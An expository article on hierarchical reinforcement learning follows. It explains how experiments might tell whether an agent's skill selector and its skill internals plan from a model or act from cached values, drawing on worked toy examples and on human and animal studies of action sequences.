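# Testing for planning separately at each level of a hierarchical agent

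## Skills, selectors and what planning means at two levels

A hierarchical agent makes decisions at two levels. At the upper level it chooses a course of action that lasts a while, such as making tea or driving to work. At the lower level it selects the many small movements that make up that course. Psychologists describe people and other animals this way, and engineers build robots and software agents on the same pattern. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, which learn from rewards how to act over several timescales at once.

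Either level can plan, using an internal model of the world to predict what each choice would lead to, or it can rely on what it has stored from past experience without making such predictions. Both methods can produce the same behaviour for years, and an agent may well plan at one level but not the other. Finding out which level plans therefore requires experiments that disturb one level at a time.

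### States, actions and skills

In reinforcement learning, time advances in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes a primitive action, the smallest thing it can do, which lasts one step and moves it to a new state. It also receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes a bird choosing between searching a new field for food and going back to the one that had many worms yesterday. The bird aims to collect as much reward as it can over time, and the value of a state is the total reward it can expect from there onwards. Many versions of the theory also multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every further step of delay. When γ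 is 1, delay does not reduce the reward.

Nothing in that vocabulary lasts longer than a single step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added courses of action that do. Their technical name for such a course is an "option", but "skill" is the commoner word, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, note in their survey of the field. A skill has three parts:

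- a set of states in which it may start;
- a rule for acting, which turns each situation along the way into a primitive action;
- a rule for stopping, which gives the probability that the skill ends in each state it reaches.

Sutton and colleagues give the example of a skill for opening a door. The skill can start only where there is a door. Its rule for acting covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops when the door is open. A robot's skill for docking with its battery charger might start only when the charger is in sight, and stop when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger. A primitive action also counts as a skill, one that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose among long and short courses of action in the same way.

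The selector is the upper level, the rule that picks the next skill whenever one ends. The skill internals are the rule for acting while a skill is running. The two are easy to confuse if one watches only the agent's movements. The agent's next action depends on its current skill as well as its state, since picking up an object and putting it down can call for different actions in the same state.

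### The skill model

To compare skills by their consequences, an agent needs some prediction of those consequences. A skill model supplies it. For a skill *o* started in state *s*, the model has a reward part and an end-state part. The reward part is the reward the agent can expect to collect while the skill runs:

r(s,o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, *k* is the number of steps the skill takes (which may differ from run to run), and E stands for the average over runs. The end-state part covers where the skill stops:

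p(s′|s,o) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(the skill stops in s′ after exactly k steps)

Despite its look, this is not quite a probability, because it has the cost of delay folded into it. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a skill always stops in the same place after three steps. Then p is 0.9³, or 0.729, although the arrival is certain. With γ at 1 it becomes an ordinary probability. The advantage of folding the delay in is that the value of choosing a skill then takes a simple form, with no separate term for how long the skill lasted:

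Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + Σ p(s′|s,o) V(s′)

The sum runs over all the states s′ where the skill might stop, and V(s′) is the value of being there.

Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, give an everyday example. A person's model of buying cinema tickets online might include a 95% chance of getting the tickets, a 3% chance that the show has sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs, along with the usual time to each result and how pleasant the process tends to be. The model doesn't include individual keystrokes. Similarly, a chess player may judge the odds of beating a particular opponent quite well without knowing what moves the opponent will make.

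An agent without skill models can still plan among skills by simulating every primitive step that each skill would produce. Its selector plans because it compares skills by their computed consequences, but this takes far more computation than using skill models. Sutton and colleagues showed how much computation skill models can save in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. When their planning procedure used single moves, the region of correctly valued squares grew by one square per round of computation. When it used skills that lead to the doorways, and the goal was itself a doorway, two rounds were enough for the whole grid. Klissarov and colleagues made the more general point that hundreds of primitive steps may be reduced to a handful of decisions about skills. A selector that looks only one skill ahead may therefore be looking many primitive steps ahead, which is one reason to test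 for such shallow planning.

### Planning and caching

An agent can get Q(s,o) in two ways. It can compute the value when it has to choose, using the skill model and the values of the states where the skill might end. It can also look up a cached value, which is an estimate it learned earlier by trying the skill many times and adjusting the estimate to fit what followed. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent whose cached values are right can pick the best skill without a model. Jensen makes the same distinction for primitive actions. An agent that has learned only the values of states must consult a model when it chooses, to find out which action leads to a good state, but an agent that has learned the values of actions directly can take the action with the highest value. Some caches store only a learned link from a situation to a response, with no numbers.

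An agent is planning, rather than acting from a cache, if it computes consequences from a model at the time of choice. Many writers use "planning" more broadly. Klissarov and colleagues use it for any computation with a model that produces or improves decisions, including computation done well in advance. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning from background planning. The distinction matters for testing. An agent might simulate experience while idle and store the results, as in Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. When it acts later, it uses a cache of values that may be excellent but cannot reflect anything it has learned since its last simulation.

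How an agent learned does not reveal how it decides. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that a neural network plans when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has no explicit model of the game, and researchers do not usually associate its kind of training with planning. The paper defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does.

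A single decision can also combine planning and caching. In the formula for Q(s,o), the value V(s′) may be a stored number. A selector can compute where a skill would end and then look up the value of that state. It plans one skill ahead and relies on cached values beyond that. This case causes most of the difficulty in telling a shallow planner from a habit.

### Four combinations

The selector and the skill internals are separate rules, so we have to ask of each whether it relies on planning or caching. Botvinick and Weinstein point out that caching, or learning from experience without a model, can shape the choice among skills and, independently, the actions inside every skill. There are everyday examples of each combination of planning and caching at the two levels.

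Making tea for a visitor can involve planning at the upper level and caching at the lower. The host considers whether the visitor would rather have coffee, settles on tea, and then puts the bag in the pot, adds the water and pours without thinking about these steps. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial on habit research, uses tea-making to illustrate how separate actions join into one chunk that runs automatically once a person has selected it. William James already held that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to start habitual sequences. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, gave this idea a modern form and tested it with a two-stage choice task. On their account, a goal-directed process chooses among options that include habits.

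The reverse can also occur, with a selector that relies on cached values and skills that plan their own steps. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a journalist whose goals follow a regular order: find out what has happened that morning, consult the editor, obtain interviews, write a draft. Because obtaining interviews was worth doing yesterday, the journalist does it again today without reconsidering. But reaching the president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident, so the journalist has to plan those steps afresh each time.

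The example comes from *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015), which also reports experimental signs of the arrangement. People chose among actions that usually led to one of two goal states. Occasionally the task diverted them to a third state, where they might collect a reward. That reward affected how often they later chose a different action leading to the goal they had been aiming at. People had attached value to that goal, although it had played no part in earning the reward, and then applied that value to whichever action led there. Health psychologists call the two levels habitual instigation and habitual execution. *Effects of behavioral performance, intrinsic reward value, and context stability*, a diary study of eating habits, gives the example of a person for whom dinner time habitually triggers the aim of eating vegetables, but who consciously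 decides to have a salad.

Caching at the higher level has a recent artificial counterpart in *AgenticCache* (2026), a system for AI agents that control a real or simulated body. Each agent stores which high-level plans have tended to follow others, such as carrying an object after going to grasp it. To choose its next plan, the agent looks up the previous plan and the current state of the task, then takes the feasible successor with the highest score. The system counts how often each successor has come next and how often a large language model, running in the background, has confirmed it as correct. The cached items are called plans, but the agent chooses among them by lookup.

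Sutton and colleagues illustrate planning at both levels with a traveller who weighs the benefits of a trip against its expense, then decides whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi. The traveller uses foresight even in finding a telephone and dialling. The example is idealised at the lowest level, since few people think about how to press a key.

A professor described in Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) illustrates caching at both levels. The professor walks to the entrance used for years, despite knowing that it has recently closed for renovation, and changes course only on noticing the mistake. Familiar surroundings prompted the choice of entrance, and the walk itself was automatic. The professor had a correct model of the building but did not use it when choosing. Short routines are probably cached at both levels more often than long ones. *Some habits are more work than others*,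 a study of self-regulation, contrasts taking a vitamin, which a person may both start and carry out automatically, with complex behaviours that are unlikely to be habitual throughout.

### Two rooms and four foods

In a toy example, an agent stands in a hall and can choose between two skills, each of which takes three steps.

| Skill | Ends in | Foods there, with their worth |
|---|---|---|
| go left | room A | apple (10), bread (4) |
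| go right | room B | cheese (8), dates (2) |

Once in a room, the agent chooses again, between skills for taking one food or the other, and its reward is the worth of the food it takes. Steps carry no penalty, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

In the skill model of "go left", r(hall, go left) is 0 because the walk brings no reward, and p(A | hall, go left) is 1 because the walk always ends in room A. The best thing to do in room A is to take the apple, which makes the value of the room 10, so Q(hall, go left) is 0 + 1 × 10 = 10. The same sum for "go right" gives 0 + 1 × 8 = 8, so a trained agent goes left and takes the apple.

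A selector that plans gets 10 and 8 by working through those sums in the hall. A reactive selector, which consults no skill models, may have stored 10 and 8 after many visits. At the level below, the skill "go left" might use a stored response for each spot along the way, or it might search for a route to room A on every trip. Combining these options gives four different agents, all of which walk to room A in three steps and take the apple.

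The planning selector and the reactive one take the same route and earn the same amount in training, but they respond differently when something changes. A cache gives fast decisions but adapts slowly. Kool and colleagues explain that after a change in the world or the task, an agent that uses a cache must relearn its stored values through experience, while a planner can correct the one part of its model that has become false and work out the consequences. The agent in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* that relies on cached values cannot adjust its behaviour until it has experienced the long-term results of carrying on as before. If the apple goes bad, or "go left" starts to lead to room B, a selector that plans can use that information on its next trip. A reactive one keeps choosing "go left" until enough poor meals have lowered its stored value of 10.

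Planning at one level does not make up for its absence at the other. Klissarov and colleagues mention a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A rigid door-opening skill will fail on it, even if going through that door is a sensible decision. The journalist risks the opposite problem and could plan skilfully how to get an interview that nobody needs any more.

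## What the selector and the skills might each be computing

"Caching" and "planning" each refer to several procedures. These procedures store different things, so they make different mistakes when the world changes, and an experimenter can look for those mistakes. A stored item is stale when a change has made it wrong and the agent has not yet corrected it. To predict what an agent will do after a change, we need to know what it stores, what it computes when it chooses, and how it corrects what it has stored.

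### Cached skill values

The simplest reactive selector keeps one number, Q(s,o), for each skill in each state, and starts the skill with the highest number. It adjusts the number whenever a skill ends. Sutton and colleagues give the rule for skills of varying length:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o) ]

Here r is the discounted reward the agent collected while the skill ran, k is the number of steps it took, and s′ is the state where it stopped. The maximum is over the skills that can start in s′. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the update moves the old value towards the new estimate. The factor γᵏ discounts the value of s′ more heavily the longer the skill runs. With γ at 0.9, a ten-step skill multiplies that value by about 0.35.

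Under this rule, a change in reward spreads backwards one skill at a time. Suppose the agent is in the hall, with stored values of 10 for "go left" and 8 for "go right", α is ½, and the apple in room A has gone bad and is now worth nothing. On the first trip the agent goes left as usual. When it arrives in room A, the stored value of taking the apple is still 10, so the value of "go left" doesn't change. The agent eats the apple, gets nothing, and lowers the value of taking it to 5. On the second trip it goes left again, and on arrival it lowers the value of "go left" to 7.5, halfway between 10 and 5. It then eats another bad apple, because 5 is still more than the 4 for bread. On the third trip the agent goes right, because 7.5 is less than 8.

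Some agents learn faster than this. Klissarov and colleagues explain that if a skill's rules for acting and stopping depend only on the current state, the agent can treat each state along the way as another place where the skill might have started. One run of the skill then provides almost as many updates to Q(s,o) as it has steps. But the agent still has to learn from experience, and Q(s,o) becomes out of date if anything further on changes, whether it is what an outcome is worth or where an action leads.

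A reactive selector can learn from simulated experience. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that learns skills for Atari games and for stacking blocks in a simulator. AgentOWL trains one selector entirely inside a learned model of what its skills do. This selector guides exploration while a second one learns from the real environment, and the first selector's share of the choices gradually falls to zero. Both selectors use a learned mapping from situations to skills and don't search the model when choosing, so AgentOWL counts as reactive when it acts.

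### Habits as repetition

A cached value is still an estimate of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that habits don't contain even that. In their account an action becomes habitual because the agent has often done it in that situation, whether or not it paid. Applied to skills, their rule stores a strength H(s,o) and changes it after every choice:

H(s,o) ← H(s,o) + α [ 1 − H(s,o) ] for the skill that the agent chose

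H(s,o) ← H(s,o) + α [ 0 − H(s,o) ] for every other skill

Neither line contains a reward. If α is 0.1 and a skill's strength starts at zero, ten repetitions in a row raise it to about 0.65, and thirty raise it to about 0.96.

Each bad apple lowers the value of going left in a reactive selector that caches values, directly or after a delay, but strengthens the habit in one that runs on habit, because the agent has gone left again. An agent driven only by habit would go left forever. In the full model of Miller and colleagues, a goal-directed process competes with the habit, which weakens once that process has produced the other choice often enough. AgenticCache is close to a value-free habit, except for the language model's confirmations.

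Habit strengths do not predict anything, so they can become unhelpful but not false. The same rule could operate inside a skill, linking each situation to a familiar movement.

### Successor features

A selector can also store what tends to follow each skill and leave open how good it is. The things it keeps track of, such as the foods the agent will get, are features, written φ (phi). The successor features ψ(s,o) (psi) are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent can expect after starting skill *o* in state *s*, if it then goes on choosing as it usually does. A separate list of weights, w, holds what each feature is worth now. To choose, the selector multiplies each amount by its weight and adds up the results:

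Q(s,o) = ψ₁(s,o) w₁ + ψ₂(s,o) w₂ + …

*Predictive representations* (2024), a review, notes that an agent can reuse learned features for a new reward simply by changing the weights. The features themselves need experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the relation behind the update for single steps: the features expected from a state are those of the next state plus the discounted features expected from there. For a skill that lasts k steps, the update becomes

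ψ(s,o) ← ψ(s,o) + α [ f + γᵏ ψ(s′,o′) − ψ(s,o) ]

where f is the discounted total of features met while the skill ran and o′ is the skill that the agent chooses next. This is the rule for cached values with features in place of reward.

In the hall, with the foods in the order apple, bread, cheese, dates, the stored features of "go left" are (1, 0, 0, 0), because the agent always takes the apple. Those of "go right" are (0, 0, 1, 0). The weights are (10, 4, 8, 2). If the agent learns that the apple is worth nothing, the first weight drops to 0. "Go left" is then worth 0, so the agent goes right at once, without using a model of where "go left" ends.

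The weakness is the assumption that the agent will act "as it usually does". If the value of dates instead rises from 2 to 12, the best plan is to go right and take the dates. But the agent has always taken the cheese in room B, so the stored features for "go right" contain no dates. The selector still values going right at 8 and goes left for an apple worth 10. The features are stale because the agent's best choice in room B has changed, even though no door or corridor has. They also go stale when a skill starts to lead somewhere new.

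*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which agents store successor features for several ways of acting, value each with the current weights, and take the action with the highest value under any of them. An agent that had also stored the features of going right and taking the dates would get the 12. According to Klissarov and colleagues, if the stored features are accurate, this method does at least as well in every state as the best of the stored ways of acting. A selector that stores successor features for many ways of acting can therefore look much like a planner.

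### One skill of lookahead

The shallowest planner stores no value for a skill at all. It keeps the two parts of the skill model, r(s,o) and p(s′|s,o), together with a cached value V(s′) for each state where a skill might end. When it has to choose, it works out r(s,o) + Σ p(s′|s,o) V(s′) for every available skill and starts the best one. V(s′) is the leaf value, where the lookahead stops. The agent can learn it from experience much as it would learn a value for a skill:

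V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵏ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Before anything changes, this selector makes the same choices as a well-trained set of cached skill values, because both have reached the same averages.

The one-skill planner's skill model and stored values can go out of date separately. If "go left" starts to lead to room B, the agent needs to correct only one entry in the skill model, and the next time it is in the hall, it computes 8 for "go left". If the apple goes bad instead, the planner still computes 0 + 10 and walks to room A, just as the reactive selector does. This is because the agent reaches the apple only after "go left" ends, so the apple's worth is counted in V(room A), which is still 10. A planner can act on the news about the apple immediately only if it looks two skills ahead, to taking the apple, or if something else has already corrected V(room A).

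### The skill model is also a cache

Planners are usually said to work from knowledge of how the world behaves, but a skill model is a rather indirect form of that knowledge. Sutton and colleagues describe how an agent can learn one by running the skill many times and correcting two estimates whenever it stops:

r(s,o) ← r(s,o) + α [ r − r(s,o) ]

p(x|s,o) ← p(x|s,o) + α [ γᵏ × 1(x = s′) − p(x|s,o) ]

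The term 1(x = s′) is 1 for the state where the skill stopped and 0 for every other state, so each run moves the stopping state's entry towards γᵏ and all other entries towards zero. If α is 1 divided by the number of runs so far, the estimates are plain averages.

These rules have the same form as the rule for cached values. A skill model is a stored average over many steps, and it holds for only one way of performing the skill. It covers less than a cached value does, because it predicts only where the skill ends and what the agent collects on the way. Within that stretch, it goes stale just as a cached value does. If someone blocks the middle of the corridor, the model will keep predicting an easy walk to room A until the agent tries the walk or rebuilds the prediction from single steps.

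The model also becomes outdated when the skill changes. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options That Achieve Faster Planning*, point out that an agent that keeps adjusting its skills has to re-estimate their models each time, which takes a lot of computation. Piriyakulkij and colleagues met the same problem in training AgentOWL, because improving a lower skill changes the transitions that a higher one has to learn about. They excluded from a skill's training any episode that used a lower skill with little practice and an unreliable record.

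The reward part has its own weakness. Suppose the second step of the walk to room A now gives a reward of −1. The walk's total should be −1, but the skill model still stores the old total of 0 and has no record of which squares the agent crosses. In *Universal Option Models*, Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues replace the stored total with the expected discounted number of visits to each state while the skill runs. Multiplying each state's visits by its current reward and adding the results gives the new total. The walk visits the changed square once, so its total immediately becomes −1. They tested the idea in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft 2, where four types of unit move in the same way but gain or lose different amounts in the same territory, so one set of stored visits served all four.

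*Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (Han and Tschiatschek, 2021) does something similar with features, adding them up only until the skill ends. Multiplying those sums by the weights gives r(s,o). The successor-feature selector uses the same arithmetic, but here the sum doesn't depend on what the agent usually does after the skill ends. For "go left", the sum contains no food, so an agent with such a model still has to plan to find out that there is an apple beyond the door.

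A selector that simulates primitive actions instead of using skill models needs a model of single steps and access to the rule each skill follows.

### Deeper search

To look two skills ahead, the selector replaces the leaf value with another round of the same calculation:

Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + Σ p(s′|s,o) max [ r(s′,o′) + Σ p(s″|s′,o′) V(s″) ]

The maximum is over the skills o′ that can start in s′. In the hall, with a bad apple and a skill model that includes its new worth, "go left" is worth 4, the larger of 0 (the apple) and 4 (the bread), and "go right" is still worth 8. The agent doesn't use the old value of room A. At any search depth, only the leaf values after the last skill can cause errors about what happens beyond the search, but errors in the skill models can affect the result at every step.

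The same step can cover all states at once. In value iteration, which Sutton and colleagues apply to skills, the agent starts with rough values V₀ and computes new ones in repeated sweeps:

Vₙ(s) = max [ r(s,o) + Σ p(s′|s,o) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

Each sweep extends the lookahead by one skill. Wan and Sutton note that if every skill's outcome is certain, the number of sweeps needed to find a policy equals the number of skills the policy runs before the task ends. If outcomes are random, more sweeps can be needed. In their small example, a policy runs 2.5 skills on average, but value iteration needs three sweeps to find it. The selector is planning only if it does these sweeps when it has to choose.

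Searching deeper takes more computation. With ten skills available in every state, there are 10,000 possible sequences of four, so most systems sample candidates. Depth also adds error, because the planner has to predict the state in which each skill hands over to the next. Klissarov and colleagues divide current methods by what they predict at that point. Some predict the whole range of possible end states. Others predict only the average, which takes less computation but is risky, because if a skill can end on either side of a wall, the average may be inside the wall. Others predict a coarse description, such as which goals the agent has reached, and lose the detail. A selector might have accurate skill models and still gain little from a long search, since small errors at each handover accumulate.

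Deep search over skills has already been implemented. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) starts with a library of trained policies for moving a simulated four-legged robot through mazes or a robot arm among cubes. A single learned model predicts where the robot may be after following any of these policies for a while. The planner samples 256 sequences of policies for the mazes, or 1,024 for the cubes, estimates the reward of each, starts on the best one and plans again later. It needs no cached leaf value, because it predicts the result of following the last policy in the sequence indefinitely.

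The system can act as several of the selectors above, depending on the probability that it switches to the next policy in the sequence at each step. If that probability is 1, every policy lasts a single step and the system plans in primitive actions. If the agent takes one action and then never switches again, the system only picks the best single policy, as a selector with several sets of successor features would. With values in between, it plans over skills, which worked best on long tasks.

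*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a system that plans at both levels. Its upper level searches over sequences of compact codes, each standing for a stretch of movement, to find the sequence whose last predicted state is closest to an image of the goal. The first predicted state in that sequence becomes the target for the lower level. The distance to the goal serves as a leaf value. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) studies a version in which the search begins with a depth of two stretches for moving a cube and twelve for a set of four rooms. Each stretch covers ten primitive steps.

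### Inside a skill

A skill can be a fixed list of primitive actions, such as three steps forward. Sutton and colleagues mention this as the classical "macro-operator" of older planning research. Execution is open-loop, meaning the agent keeps its place in the list and computes nothing else while the skill runs. In their four-room grid, a move goes in the intended direction only two times in three, so a list of three moves goes exactly as intended in about 30% of runs. The list also no longer fits when an action's effect changes or the skill starts from a slightly different place.

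In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a more flexible version. Their planner searches over sequences of learned codes, and a decoder turns each code into four primitive actions suited to the starting state. The same code can therefore produce different movements in different states, but once the first action has begun, nothing the agent sees can change the other three. They do not call the system hierarchical, because planning over codes looks no further ahead than planning over raw blocks of four actions, but it is still a clear case of a selector that plans over short, fixed runs of behaviour.

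Most skills in hierarchical reinforcement learning are cached closed-loop policies. They store a response for each state, and the agent looks up the response for the state it is in. If it slips sideways on the way to a doorway, it looks up the response for the new square. Such a policy often learns from its own reward, such as a point for reaching the doorway, which is separate from the reward for the whole task. If that is its only reward, the worth of the food in the next room never affected what the policy learned. Changing that worth will therefore not make the policy outdated, but moving the doorway or changing what the primitive actions do will.

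In the remaining case, the skill plans its own primitive actions. It receives a target from the selector and uses a stored model of single steps to search for the actions it predicts will bring it nearest to that target. In HWM, the lower level does this, carries out the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Within the skill, only the one-step model can become outdated, and correcting it for one square is enough for the skill to find a new route. But the new route may take longer or collect different rewards, so a skill that replans well can make the selector's model of that skill wrong.

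How often such a skill replans affects how it looks from outside. The HWM robot arm replans at every step, but Xiang and Liu's version can carry out ten primitive actions before it replans, and during those steps it looks the same as a fixed list of actions. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a related hierarchy in which the lower level can aim for either the next predicted target or the last one in the upper level's plan.

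The selector may also interrupt a skill before it finishes. Sutton and colleagues let the selector stop a skill whenever another choice had a higher value. In a navigation task, this cut the journey from 600 steps to 474 because the agent no longer had to reach every landmark on its route. A change of direction during a skill therefore does not by itself show that the skill reacts to its surroundings.

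### What each procedure stores

| Procedure | What it stores | What it works out when choosing | What makes the stored part stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selector** | | | |
| Habit | Strength of each skill in each state | Which strength is highest | Nothing, as it makes no prediction |
| Cached skill values | Q(s,o) | Which value is highest | Any later change in worth or in where actions and skills lead |
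| Successor features | ψ(s,o) and the weights w | ψ multiplied by w | New destinations, or a new best choice later on (for ψ) |
| One-skill lookahead | Skill models and V | r + Σ p V for each skill | A change within the skill (for its model) or beyond it (for V) |
| Deeper search | Skill models, usually with V at the end | Values along whole sequences of skills | A change within any skill (for its model) or beyond the last one (for V) |
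| **Skill internals** | | | |
| Fixed sequence | A list of actions | Only its place in the list | New effects of actions, or a different starting point |
| Cached closed-loop policy | A response for each state | The response to the current state | New effects of actions, or a new target |
| Planning in primitive actions | A one-step model | A sequence of actions towards the target | New effects of actions |

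In principle, any kind of selector can be combined with any kind of skill. AgentOWL uses learned responses at both levels, Farebrother and colleagues search over cached policies, and HWM searches at both levels. Xiang and Liu kept HWM's lower-level search but replaced the upper one with a small network that maps the current state and the goal directly to a choice. The upper model still predicts where that choice leads, to give the lower level a target, but the agent no longer compares alternatives at the upper level. Average success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated tasks and stayed the same on the fourth, so an agent's success at a long task is poor evidence that its selector searches.

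## Finding where one skill ends and the next begins

An experimenter has to change something at or beyond the end of a skill to test the selector alone, and something before that end to test the skill's internals. Both tests depend on knowing where skills start and stop, which an agent's movements do not show. Dezfouli and Balleine give the example of a person who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The person then walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses, and makes no further decision until choosing from the menu. Someone watching would see a continuous walk, and could just as well suppose that the person made a new decision at the kerb.

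### Three signs in behaviour

One sign that two actions belong to the same skill is that the agent goes on to the second after seeing a good reason not to. The selector can respond to a new state when a skill ends, but during open-loop execution the agent ignores state changes. *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, by Dezfouli and Balleine, describes several cases. In one, monkeys learned to push three buttons that lit up in a fixed order. When the experimenters changed which button lit up third, the monkeys still pushed the old one on the first trial, and sometimes on the second. In another, rats learned to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, and the experimenters then rotated the maze 180 degrees. Moderately trained rats headed for the same part of the room as before, which now meant turning the other way. Rats with much more training made the turn they had learned.

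If an agent continues from one action to the next despite a change midway, that is good evidence that the two actions belong to one skill. Adjusting to the change is only weak evidence that they are separate, because a cached closed-loop skill can also adjust.

Response speed can also suggest where one skill ends and the next begins. In the serial reaction time task, a person presses the key that matches the position of a mark on a screen. Responses become faster when the marks follow a repeating order than when the order is random. If the task lets animals respond early, they often press before the next cue appears, which gives a negative reaction time. *Striatal and Hippocampal Involvement in Motor Sequence Chunking* describes responses within a chunk, or group of joined movements, as usually about equally fast except for the first, which is slower. A slow response therefore suggests a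 new chunk is starting.

A reactive selector can also respond quickly, so comparing performance with random order is useful. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that an agent that had only stored the right key for each mark should speed up in both conditions. Speed is still an uncertain guide to chunk size. *Dynamic Sensorimotor Planning during Long-Term Sequence Learning* found that chunk size correlated with overall response speed only in the early days of training. Chunk size levelled off after about a week, and a third factor may have produced the early correlation.

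The remaining sign is dependence between successive choices. If the agent chooses afresh after its first action a₁, its second action a₂ should depend on the state s₂ it has reached and not on how it got there:

Pr(a₂ | s₂, a₁) = Pr(a₂ | s₂)

If the two actions belong to one skill, the equation will often fail. Such failures can reveal closed-loop skills as well as fixed sequences. But people also let one action influence the next for other reasons, such as preferring to alternate hands, and a good experiment has to rule these out.

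### Two choices or one

Dezfouli and Balleine looked for all three signs in fifteen people, who each completed 270 trials of a two-stage game. Each trial began with a black screen and a choice between two keys, one for each hand. One key led to the first of two coloured slot machines on 70% of trials and to the second on the other 30%. The other key had the opposite odds. At the slot machine, the person chose between the same two keys again and either won money or did not. Each key on each machine paid out with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2. On every trial, the computer had a one in seven chance of resetting these probabilities at random, so people had to keep looking for the best key. They knew that the odds of reaching each machine would stay the same.

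Earlier studies with this kind of task had examined only the first key. Suppose a person presses the left key, reaches the machine it rarely leads to, and wins. Someone who plans should switch to the right key, which leads to that machine more often, while someone who relies on cached values should press left again because doing so was just followed by a win. The fifteen people did some of each. A win made them more likely to repeat the first key whichever machine it had led to, but this effect was stronger after a common transition than after a rare one. Researchers usually interpret this mix as planning and caching competing for control of each key press.

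Dezfouli and Balleine offered another explanation, that a person who wins after pressing left and then right may store "left, right" as a single action and choose it again as a whole. The first key press then looks like a cached choice, although the selector may have picked the sequence by predicting its result. Both explanations fit the first key press, but they lead to different predictions for the second. If people choose afresh at each machine, what they pressed at the other machine on the last trial shouldn't matter. If they are running a sequence, they should press the same second key even when they arrive at a different machine.

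To separate the two, they analyzed only trials on which the machine differed from the one on the previous trial. People tended to repeat the second key after a win if they had also repeated the first key. In a logistic regression modeling the log-odds of repeating the second key, the interaction between these two conditions was 1.02 (standard error 0.38). It was 1.33 after a rare transition and 0.93 after a common one. Winning had no significant effect by itself. This is the important control, because people who had simply carried over a preference for the winning key to the other machine would have repeated it whichever key they pressed first.

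The reaction times fitted the same account. After a win, people who had repeated the first key were faster at the second stage if they completed the old sequence than if they broke it off. No such difference appeared after a loss, so switching keys does not by itself explain the extra time. A later review, *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019), put the times at under 379 milliseconds for completed sequences and over 437 milliseconds for the others. People tended to repeat the second key only when they had won the previous trial, repeated the first key and responded quickly.

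A single previous trial is only a small part of a person's experience, so Dezfouli and Balleine also fitted models to each person's whole run of choices. Eight flat models chose one key press at a time, using a mix of planning and cached values. Eight hierarchical models planned over both single presses and two-press sequences. The exceedance probability, which is the probability that one family is more common than the other in the population, was 0.993 for the hierarchical family and 0.006 for the flat one. Removing the influence of sequences on the second key press made the hierarchical models fit worse.

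The evidence that people joined the two key presses is strong for this game, though the sample was small and neither family matched every pattern. For example, people who had won and then changed their first key repeated the second key less than half the time, while both families predicted they would repeat it half the time.

The same sign was harder to find in animals. In *Learning the structure of the world*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2019) gave eight rats a version with two levers, in which a steady or blinking light replaced the slot machines. At first the rats did not treat a trial as having two stages. If pressing left and then right had brought food, they began the next trial by pressing right, because that press had come just before the food. They began repeating the first press instead only after more than ten sessions. An animal may therefore divide a task differently from the experimenter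 who designed it.

After much more training, the rats did repeat the second press of a winning sequence under the wrong light (interaction 0.494, p = 0.027). But this effect appeared only in the last of three test sessions, and it did not appear in three supplementary experiments. In the first two test sessions the rats were not telling the lights apart, perhaps because they checked the food tray between presses. The experimenters then cancelled any trial in which a rat did so. In the supplementary experiments, rats often pressed the levers to no effect during a pause between trials, which may have disrupted their sequences. The failures to find the effect do not show whether the rats had formed no sequences or had formed them and stopped them midway.

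### The unnoticed third action

These results locate a boundary, but they do not show how the selector works. Dezfouli and Balleine assumed that people chose a sequence by predicting its outcome, but noted that a cached value for the whole sequence would explain their data equally well. They proposed adding a third choice to the game to distinguish between these explanations.

In a task with three presses, A1, A2 and A3, the experimenter first establishes that people perform A1 and A2 as a unit, then changes what that pair leads to or what its outcome is worth. If people stop choosing the pair, their selector has used the new information. If they keep choosing it, the selector may be relying on a cached value, but Dezfouli and Balleine warned that the person may instead have joined all three presses into one sequence. The outcome of A1 and A2 would then fall in the middle of a longer skill,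 where the selector does not evaluate it, so even a selector that plans would appear habitual.

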